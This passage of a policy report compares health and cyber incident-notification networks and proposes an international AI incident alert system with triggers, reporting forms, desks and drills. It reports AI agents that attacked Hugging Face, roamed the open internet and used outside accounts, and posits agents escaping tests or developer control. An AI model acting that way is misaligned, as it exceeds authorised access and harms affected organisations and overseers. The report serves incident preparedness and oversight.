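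In the 2024 exercise, all 35 participants could receive email and all 35 joined a video call, but the organisers reached only 21 by telephone, and only 20 notified WHO of the simulated outbreak. Testing by email alone would have missed both problems.

The 2023 exercise simulated a radiological event. Of the 33 participants, 30 notified WHO, but only 17 contacted another agency in their own country. This is a poor result, because in such an event a health ministry needs help from the nuclear regulator more than from other doctors. The organisers counted only the contacts they could see by email, so the true number may be higher. Still, participants consulted other agencies more often in most of the influenza exercises, even though health ministries already know how to respond to influenza.

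### What holds them back

Political clearance would be the hardest obstacle to fix with training. Over 35 per cent of the focal points in the 2019 survey said that officials in other ministries or agencies had to approve a notification before it went to WHO. Even a trained focal point who is on duty and certain of the facts can therefore have to wait for a trade ministry to open in the morning.

Packer and colleagues also asked what affected how promptly focal points reported:

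| Factor | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Concern about how WHO would use the information | 53% |
| Uncertainty over how to report | 53% |
| Confidentiality of reports | 45% |
| Lack of authority to notify | 41% |
| Political challenges | 41% |
| Damage to the country's image | 40% |
| Too little money | 34% |
| Damage to tourism or trade | 33% |
| Too few staff | 31% |

Most of the factors near the top concern trust and authority, while money and staff come lower. The uncertainty over how to report is surprising, because 93 per cent of the same respondents said they knew their duties well. One explanation is that officials know the rules in general but have rarely used them. Of the respondents, 13 per cent had never sent a notification.

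Field epidemiologists, who investigate outbreaks on the ground, put more weight on staffing. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) surveyed 56 of them. 23 said that staff being too busy to report had a high impact, and another 26 said it had some. The sample is small and covers one region, but the two surveys are compatible, because a report can stall in an overworked clinic before it reaches the capital and again while ministries decide whether to send it abroad.

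It is harder to establish how often governments deliberately hide an outbreak. *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations*, which summarises the research that included the survey, found no evidence of intentional non-compliance. However, 5 per cent of survey respondents said they had at some time decided not to notify WHO of a possible emergency. Most of the reasons they gave were innocent, such as the outbreak being local, but one respondent wrote "maybe fear of its impact". Because the survey was developed with WHO, few officials would admit to more than that.

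Since September 2025, amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR) have required each state that did not reject them to name a National IHR Authority, which coordinates how the regulations are carried out across its government. It can be the same office as the focal point, whose role stays the same. A senior authority could get a notification past a reluctant ministry, but it could also become another office that has to approve the notification. Governments can prevent this extra approval step by giving the focal point written power to notify first and inform ministers afterwards.

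### The United Nations cyber directory

The United Nations (UN) opened its Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory on 9 May 2024. It lists officials whom other governments can contact about a serious cyber incident, such as an attack on a power grid that seems to come from the officials' country.

Governments took years to agree on the directory. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026), a history published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), traces the proposal to a 2015 report by government experts. A working group open to all UN members agreed to set up the directory in 2022 and settled its procedures in 2023. The UN invited nominations in January 2024.

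A state can nominate diplomatic contacts, technical contacts or both. Diplomatic contacts can ask whether an incident was deliberate, and technical contacts can help to stop it. The working group's chair proposed in OEWG (2023) that a state could name either an institution or an individual. This makes it easy to join, but if the directory lists only one person, nobody will answer when that person is asleep or has left the job. The health regulations avoid this problem by requiring states to name an office.

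By the day the directory opened, 92 states had nominated a contact point. The number rose to 112 by December 2024, 116 by February 2025 and more than 120 by October 2025, according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*. The latest figure is a little over 60 per cent of the UN's 193 members. Most governments that were keen to join seem to have done so in the first year.

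### Contact checks and the first exercise

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs manages the directory and tests it every six months with a "ping", an email that asks each contact to confirm receipt. An official of the office gave the results of the December 2024 test to the working group, and Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) carries a transcript. Contacts had 48 hours to reply. (Dominioni gives 24.)

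Of the 281 contacts, 179 (64 per cent) replied in time, 22 replied late and 67 did not reply. The briefing did not account for the other 13.

The office also broke the results down by state, which the IAEA does not do for its tests. Every contact replied in 46 states, only some replied in another 46, and none replied in 20. At least one contact therefore replied in 92 of the 112 states, or 82 per cent. Those 92 states make up only 48 per cent of UN members, so a government that picked another member at random would have had about an even chance of finding a contact who answered.

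The 64 per cent is higher than the 42 per cent that the IAEA reported for its own contact points in the same year, but the UN test was probably much easier. A test sent on a Tuesday with a 48-hour limit gives every office at least one working day to reply, whereas a nuclear warning point has 30 minutes to reply to a ConvEx-1a drill, which can come at any hour.

When a state fails a test, the office sensibly sends its permanent mission a formal note with the result and asks for any corrections, without criticising the state in public. It also keeps the exact time of each test secret, but the first two tests fell on 10 June and 10 December, so an attentive official could have guessed the date of a third. The office should vary the interval between tests.

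Even this modest programme does more than many similar directories. Before the launch, UNIDIR (2023) reviewed how other organisations ran their directories and found that only a few secretariats sent test messages.

The disarmament office ran the first simulation in March 2025 with UNIDIR and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology. There were four three-hour online sessions, held on different days and timed to suit different time zones, and each state could send up to two contacts to one of them. Participants exchanged information about an invented incident. Cost and logistics limited the exercise to English. States that had not yet nominated a contact could also take part, which was a good way to recruit them.

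Dominioni records that the exercise took place but gives no results. Participants had registered weeks earlier and were at their computers when it began, so it could test whether they were able to communicate usefully, but not whether anyone could reach them.

### What the permanent forum has done since

The working group ended in July 2025. Its final report called for regular pings and simulations, and transferred the directory to a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism on ICT security. The forum held an organisational meeting in March 2026 and its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July.

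It does not appear to have changed the directory's rules so far. At the July session, delegates mostly praised the directory and proposed improvements, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, an automatic transcript. Argentina wanted smaller thematic groups to draft recommendations and the full membership to negotiate them later. The groups' first meetings are scheduled for 7 to 11 December, according to Global Partners Digital (2026).

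Governments disagree about how much the directory should do. According to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian association, the Russian delegation wanted to improve the directory and also called for legally binding agreements on information security. CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* reports that the European Union sees the directory mainly as a tool for states that have no other means of contact, and wants it to complement existing channels.

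Vanuatu made the most practical objection. Its officials already have to deal with the directory, a round-the-clock network under the UN's cybercrime convention, regional arrangements and direct links between technical teams. The same few people often run all of them. Each new network seems like little extra work to the organisation that creates it, but it takes up staff time in a small government, and an official with four mailboxes to watch may miss an urgent message.

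### The three networks compared

| | Nuclear | Health | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Binding for accidents that could affect another state; otherwise a standard or voluntary | Binding | None |
| Trigger | Actual or likely release across a border, with no numerical threshold | Four listed diseases, or two out of four questions | Each state decides |
| Central desk | Receives, checks and forwards messages at any hour | Receives notifications at any hour and informs other states | Maintains the list; states contact each other directly |
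| Verification | Centre checks the meaning of a message and can ask about unofficial reports | WHO can ask about unofficial reports; first reply due in 24 hours | None by the UN |
| Drills | Three levels, from contact checks to a simulated accident | Regional exercises, such as Crystal | Email test every six months; first simulation in 2025 |

The contact list was the easiest part to copy. Nearly every government named a health focal point, and more than 120 voluntarily joined the cyber directory within 18 months. Nominating an official takes little effort and does not commit the government to anything in a crisis.

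Dominioni found that early proposals for pings and simulations won little support in the working group. They did better after governments had agreed on the contact-point directory, because supporters could then present the tests as a way to make it work.

Governments were much less willing to accept limits on their control over what they report. In the cyber talks, proposals for mandatory message templates, openness about states' own cyber capabilities and a council to decide who was behind an attack all failed to win wide support. Delegations wanted each state to decide what to share and how. Some also resisted separate contact points for private companies. Leaving these out would matter more for AI incidents, because the company usually holds the evidence.

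This reluctance is partly because a question sent through the directory about a cyber incident can sound like an accusation, since the state that receives it may be the attacker. By contrast, a government that reports an outbreak or a reactor accident is usually admitting to bad luck or a mistake. Russia, the European Union and the United Kingdom were among those that raised concerns about expanding the directory or using it to judge other states' conduct. They disagree on most other cyber issues, so their shared concern makes a central office with the power to verify cyber incidents unlikely soon.

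The timing of disasters probably matters too. Governments accepted binding duties on nuclear accidents within months of Chernobyl, and on disease outbreaks two years after SARS. The cyber directory did not follow a comparable disaster. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that governments accept stronger obligations soon after another country's failure to report an emergency has harmed them.

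Supporters of a voluntary directory can argue that officials who practise together will trust each other more in an incident. Tonga's experience partly supports this. After an attack on its health system in 2025, existing relationships with partners brought help quickly and later led to a joint public statement with Australia and New Zealand about who was responsible. But Tonga, which praised the UN directory in the same statement, credited this help to relationships built over years, including regional work between technical teams. Argentina made a similar point in July, saying that success depended not only on pings but on states trusting the directory enough to use it in an incident.

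## Setting up and testing an alert system for AI

An AI alert system could copy the nuclear network's use of named contacts, short reporting forms and regular drills. Governments would have to work out other matters from scratch, most importantly which incidents to report and who should report them.

Researchers have been proposing such systems since at least June 2024, when Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, urged the two governments to draw on past examples. The most detailed proposal, Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, came after the Beijing summit of May 2026. It recommends a voluntary line between civilian agencies for urgent technical facts. Karson and Koh argue that the existing lines are too slow and too political. Calls on the two countries' defence telephone link require 48 hours' notice, and calls on the Beijing–Washington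 hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's Belgrade embassy in 1999 and the Hainan air collision in 2001. They therefore want officials to use the AI channel routinely between emergencies, so that calls are less likely to go unanswered during one.

### What triggers an alert

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when a release may cross a border, and plant operators sort emergencies into four classes. AI has no equivalent of a radiation reading, so governments would have to choose whether to base alerts on the amount of harm or on a list of dangerous situations.

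Counting harm looks more objective. *Incident reporting*, an undated proposal on a personal website, would have governments report any AI incident that:

- kills or seriously harms more than one person;
- costs more than $200,000; or
- disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour.

With a damage threshold of $200,000, an ordinary software failure at a bank could set off an international alert. Almost nothing would set one off at $1 billion, California's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is 5,000 times higher. A figure in between might work better, but no figure helps much on the first day of an incident, because nobody has added up the damage yet.

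*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes three situations that should trigger an international response even if no harm has been confirmed: a model helps someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone copies a model's weights out of the developer's systems, or the developer loses control of the model. The idea comes from the health regulations' list of diseases that countries must always report. It suits AI because a developer may see the dangerous event in its own records but never see the harm, which happens somewhere else.

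Gomez and colleagues built these situations into eight criteria and tested the criteria on ten incidents. Five incidents qualified for a coordinated international response, two for sharing information and three for neither. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe incidents with a clear AI cause. But the test was small, and the people who wrote the criteria ran it themselves. One of the three incidents that qualified for neither was an alleged ricin plot, which many governments would want to know about.

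Gradual harm is harder to fit into an alert system. OpenAI estimates that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This harm has no clear start or end and occurs in many countries at once, so an alert for it would never end. Gomez and colleagues suggest reacting only when the rate changes abnormally. Karson and Koh leave slow problems out of their channel. That is the better choice for urgent alerts, because a monthly report would handle slow problems just as well.

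American and Chinese officials discussed another trigger for an alert in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, each side might tell the other when an autonomous system has done something that could look like an attack.

A workable rule would combine these ideas in three classes, based on what other governments need to do.

| Class | When it applies | Example |
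|---|---|---|
| Urgent | An AI system may cause serious harm abroad and nobody has stopped it; it has helped someone towards a weapon of mass destruction; someone has stolen a dangerous model's weights; or another government could mistake the event for an attack | An agent of unknown origin is breaking into companies' networks |
| Warning | Someone has stopped the AI system, but people abroad need to check their records or fix a flaw | The Medicare breach, once OpenAI knew of it |
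| Notice | Nobody abroad needs to act, but the same failure could happen elsewhere | An agent escapes from a test, and staff stop it before it reaches anyone else's systems |

An officer who is unsure should choose the higher class and lower it later. Small incidents with the same cause should count as one incident. By 25 September 2026 OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations about harmful or unexpected activity by its models, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Many of these cases might not have justified an alert on their own, but dozens across several kinds of institution did justify one. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to group computer incidents that share a root cause.

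Governments have not agreed on any threshold for AI alerts, and they may never fully agree on one. But the nuclear treaty has operated for 40 years without defining "radiological safety significance". Drills can also show where governments interpret a definition differently, so that they can rewrite it before an emergency.

### Who sends it

A nuclear warning normally comes from the state that had the accident, though another state may also report the radiation if it detects it first. In an AI incident, the developer's state, the victim's state or a third state could be the first to know.

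The American plan relies on the government of the developer's country to send the alert. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the United States and China should each be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving their own models. The developer's government is best placed to obtain the company's records and have the model shut down, so its alert should be the most complete. But the alert may come late, because the company may not know what its model has done.

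The victim's state will often see the damage first. It can describe what happened to its own systems but may not know which model was responsible or whether AI was involved.

The government that first learns of an incident should send the alert, leaving the origin blank if necessary. The others should add what they know under the same incident number, so that their messages are not mistaken for reports of separate incidents. Companies should also keep warning victims directly, as OpenAI did in September, because a telephone call is faster than a message passed through two governments. They should tell their own government too, so that it can warn others who may be at risk.

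### Who receives it and who runs the desk

The nuclear system separates the warning point, which is staffed around the clock, from the authority with the expertise to interpret alerts. The same division suits AI. A government's cyber security centre could be the warning point if it already works around the clock, with an expert from the AI safety institute or regulator on call. Small governments such as Vanuatu's would then not have to monitor another mailbox.

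For the US–China channel, Karson and Koh suggest the State Department, which already runs a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Chinese counterparts would be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. Diplomats know how to word a delicate message, but the two countries' technical staff should be able to talk to each other without waiting for them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an AI incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

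Developers need contact points too. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes named incident contacts at the companies and the responsible government agency, with emergency telephone lines open at all hours. A government that found an unknown AI agent in its systems could then ask every large developer within an hour whether it was theirs.

The IAEA runs the nuclear desk but, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out, can only inform its members and the UN Security Council if a state breaks its commitments. An AI desk that only receives, checks and forwards messages would therefore not need inspectors or the power to punish. Governments have several options for running it:

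- **No desk.** Karson and Koh would start with the United States and China alone, because these two lead in AI and a small group is easier to coordinate.
- **An existing UN body.** *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, suggests extending the International Telecommunication Union's work with national cyber response teams to AI incidents.
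- **A new agency.** *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, to be set up by 2028. It also warns that diplomacy is slow compared with AI development, and that companies could gain too much influence over such a body.

Creating a new agency would take too long for a first step. A line between two countries is quicker to set up, but it would not have helped Australia in the Medicare case. Without a central desk, a government that wanted to warn 39 others would have to contact each one separately.

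The cheapest option might be for three national cyber centres to share an alert desk. If they were about eight time zones apart, each could cover its own daytime, including weekends, and none would need a new night shift. China or the United States might distrust a desk run by the other's allies, so the two should keep their own channel and use the same form as the desk.

Such a desk could begin with voluntary reports. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends drafting treaty frameworks in advance so that governments could adopt them quickly in a crisis. This fits the history of the nuclear and health rules, and governments could then make a tested form and contact list binding.

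### What goes on the form

The nuclear system has a separate form for the most serious emergencies, and states can send it with gaps. The first AI form should fit on one page and give:

- the class of alert, the sender and a contact number;
- when the incident began and when someone discovered it, in UTC;
- what the AI system has done;
- whether the developer has stopped it, and whether the victims have shut it out;
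- the developer and model, if known;
- the countries and types of organisation affected;
- what recipients should do now;
- what the sender does not yet know;
- which earlier message this one corrects, if any; and
- who may see the information.

Karson and Koh would base a template on the OECD's reporting framework, the public AI Incident Database and other sources. These sources would be more useful for the full report that follows an alert than for the alert itself. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) considers the public databases better suited to public accountability than to government use, and an officer cannot fill in the OECD framework's 29 items at 3 a.m.

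The form should also state that sending it is not an admission of fault. This would avoid the legal delays that the nuclear form's treaty box can cause. The EU's code of practice applies the same principle to company reports, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

### Checking the message

Like the Incident and Emergency Centre, an AI desk could check who sent a message and what it means, but not whether it is true. Its officer would call the sender back on a listed number, because an impostor can now imitate an official's voice as well as a letterhead. The officer would then clarify ambiguous words such as "contained", which could mean that the developer has shut the agent down or only that one victim has locked it out.

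Checking whether the account is true takes much longer, because the evidence is in the company's records. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis appeared on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

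The desk should therefore mark a first alert as unconfirmed and send it anyway. Independent investigators can check the facts afterwards, and they, not the company, should decide which period to examine.

### Who may read it

The sender of a nuclear report decides who may read it. AI alerts need tighter limits, because the recipient may be a rival. A report could reveal what an unreleased model can do or how poorly a company protects its weights. Details of an unfixed software flaw would help anyone who wanted to exploit it. Triolo, the technology consultant, told VOA that whether the US–China channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

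Splitting the message would remove much of the risk. All contact points would get advice on what to do, but only the organisation that can fix a flaw would get its technical details until a repair was ready. Victims could decide whether to be named. OpenAI already withholds the names of organisations it notifies if they need protection. The desk could publish a summary once the danger had passed.

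Karson and Koh would go further, keeping intelligence and accusations off the channel and leaving clearly hostile acts by a state to other mechanisms. This is sensible in principle but hard to apply on the first day of an incident. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer's government may not know whether the thief works for a criminal gang or for the government it would be alerting. Even with a standard reporting form, it will sometimes prefer to say nothing.

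### How quickly it should arrive

The IAEA suggests that a state where an accident happens warn its neighbours within one hour and the centre within two. *Incident reporting* would give governments 48 hours, which is too long if an AI agent is still active. According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, American nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to notify their regulator, depending on how severe the incident is. A similar range would suit AI alerts.

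| Class | Company tells its government | Government tells affected states and the desk | Desk tells all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Warning | 24 hours | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Notice | 7 days | 7 days | In a weekly summary |

An urgent alert would then reach every member within two and a half hours of the company's first suspicion. The time limit should run from suspicion because confirmation can take days. A company or government that was wrong would send a correction and face no penalty for an honest mistake.

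### Where the nuclear comparison is weakest

Private developers hold most of the facts about AI incidents. Companies also run many nuclear plants, but they need a licence and have a regulator that knows the plant. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a forum post, adds that a trigger works only if somebody has the data to detect when it has been met. Triolo would put domestic reporting rules first. Karson and Koh agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped, but would set up the alert channel now because waiting for mature rules may take too long. Their case is stronger, since officials can agree on contacts and a form while legislators work on the reporting rules. But until those rules exist, the channel will carry only what companies choose to tell their governments.

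AI incidents can also spread faster than people can send messages. An agent that copies itself or attacks many targets at once could do most of its damage within minutes, so an alert system with a one-hour deadline would not save the first victims. Companies would need automatic shut-offs to protect them. An alert could still help later victims and stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The known cases were slower. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two days and the Medicare breach stayed unreported for months, although slow incidents may be easier to discover.

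The lack of fallout is harder to overcome, because a neighbouring country can detect a radioactive plume but not the theft of a model's weights. Intrusions by AI agents are a partial exception, because the victim can find traces in its own systems. Its government could then ask others whether the agent came from one of their companies. Governments could agree to answer such questions within 24 hours, as states must when WHO asks them about an outbreak. If a model escapes its developer's control but never leaves the developer's computers, outsiders may have nothing to find. An alert system cannot reveal these cases on its own, but independent inspectors or employees who report problems could reveal some of them.

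### How it would have worked for Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 it knew it had been attacked but not by whom, and OpenAI did not realise until a week after the attack ended that its own agents were probably responsible. Both companies are based in the United States, so the US government could have heard from both. Other governments had an interest because people and organisations in their countries use the platform.

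| Date | What happened | Alert that was possible |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them | Urgent alert from the United States, origin unknown, if Hugging Face had told the government |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an autonomous agent | The same alert, from any government that read the announcement |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | American update naming the developer |
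| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | Further details only |

The United States could have sent the first alert on 13 July, three days before the public announcement, if Hugging Face had recognised the intruder as an AI agent by then and told the government at once. By 16 July Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Any government could then have advised its organisations to check their accounts on the platform and asked its developers to search their records.

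It is less certain that this question would have led to OpenAI sooner. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found in its own investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The companies had already been in touch without realising that they were dealing with the same incident. A general question to all developers might therefore have failed too, while one with specific details to search for would have had a better chance.

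An alert sent after 20 July would have given a day's extra warning at most, because OpenAI made its own announcement on the 21st. Nearly all the benefit would have come from an alert in the week before, which would have had to omit the developer's name. A system that only let governments report incidents involving their own models would not have produced an alert that week.

The case also shows why the form needs separate answers on whether the victim has shut the agent out and whether the developer has stopped it. Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own platform by 13 July. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the models seem to have been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them. OpenAI (2026) later found that they had also used four accounts on four other services. The alert should have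 stayed in the urgent class until OpenAI confirmed that it had shut the agents down.

The first notice would have needed corrections. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face initially reported access to limited internal datasets and credentials, and was still assessing the effect on customers. On 27 July it added findings about customer content, and it later corrected the attack's duration. On 30 July it corrected its account of which outside parties were involved. These changes would not have justified delaying the first notice, which gave recipients enough information to start checking.

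Hugging Face also needed help beyond an alert. Its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked some of the work, so they used an open-weight model they could run themselves. OpenAI later gave the company access with fewer restrictions. Developers could approve response teams in advance, as governments register teams with RANET, so that victims do not have to negotiate access during an attack.

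OpenAI's statement of 21 July and its updates mention notices to Hugging Face, the owners of affected services and a software vendor, but none to a government. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

### AI exercises so far

Organisations have already held several exercises on AI crises, mostly to practise making decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers facing a simulated crisis. In the United States, RAND has run a series in which participants play the president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to a new development in AI. The Institute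 for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a workshop with crisis scenarios at a symposium in Washington that April.

These exercises can show whether officials understand the problem and where they disagree, but they cannot test whether an alert would have reached those officials, because the organisers had already assembled them.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has come closer to testing an alert system. According to SecurityWeek, its first AI incident exercise involved companies and foreign participants and covered how they share information and respond. The agency planned to put the lessons into a playbook and test the playbook in a second exercise. This is a good sequence because the second exercise can show whether the first led to any improvement.

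### A drill programme

An AI alert network should start with contact checks. The desk would send each warning point six test messages a year, at hours chosen at random from the whole week, without announcing the fortnight in which a test will fall. Governments would agree to these tests once, when they join. On average, four or five of the six would fall outside office hours. The duty officer would have 30 minutes to acknowledge the message and answer a simple question about it, such as which country the imaginary victim is in. The expert on call would then have an hour to reply. The desk should test the developers' contact points in the same way.

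The main result of a test should be the share of states in which an expert replied in time, out of all the states the system is meant to protect. Suppose 60 states join, 54 acknowledge a test, and in 45 of those an expert also replies in time. That is 75 per cent of members but only 23 per cent of the UN's 193 states, and the desk should publish both figures. For developers, the share should be out of every company that a reporting law covers, not just those that volunteered for the test.

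Twice a year the desk could publish the rates by region, role and time of day, without ranking individual states.

The next drills, also held twice a year, would practise filling in the form. Every member would receive the same two-page scenario and have two hours to choose a class and complete the form. The desk could base scenarios on the facts of the Hugging Face attack as they stood on 13, 16 and 20 July, or on the ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues used. Some scenarios should need no alert, or officers will learn to report every software fault.

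These drills would show whether governments apply the same threshold. If 18 of 30 states called an incident urgent, nine called it a warning and three would not have reported it, the definitions would need more work. The desk should also measure how long each state took and how many essential fields it got right. It could test whether the form conveys the facts by giving each completed form to an official in another country who has not read the scenario, and asking what they would do. The desk should calculate results across all members, counting a missing form as a failure. Since the incidents are invented or already public, it can publish the scenarios, the model answers and the spread of replies.

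Governments should hold a joint exercise every two years with at least two developers and a company that plays the victim. Duty staff would take part from their normal desks without knowing the starting hour. The controllers would give part of the evidence to each developer, part to the victim and part to a third state, so that none of them could understand the incident alone. One developer would have secret instructions to report nothing for the first six hours, and the other participants would have to decide what to do without its reports.

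The exercise should also include false public statements and an action that looks like an attack by a state. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by a humanitarian worker, raises the questions of who declares an international AI emergency and who speaks to the public when false messages are spreading. If governments have conflicting answers to these questions, or none, it is better that they find out in an exercise than in a real emergency.

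Evaluators from countries that are not playing should record when:

- the first sign appeared in a developer's records;
- the developer noticed it;
- the developer told its government;
- the first alert reached another state; and
- an organisation in that state took a protective step.

The last of these times matters most, because an alert protects people only if someone acts on it. The success rate should be the share of organisations needing a warning in the scenario that acted in time, including those in countries outside the network. If 40 organisations needed one and 26 acted in time, the rate would be 65 per cent, even if every government had met its own deadline. The organisers should publish the full table of times within six months, leaving out only security details. If developers object to being named, the first report could call them A and B, provided they agree beforehand to be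 named in the next one.
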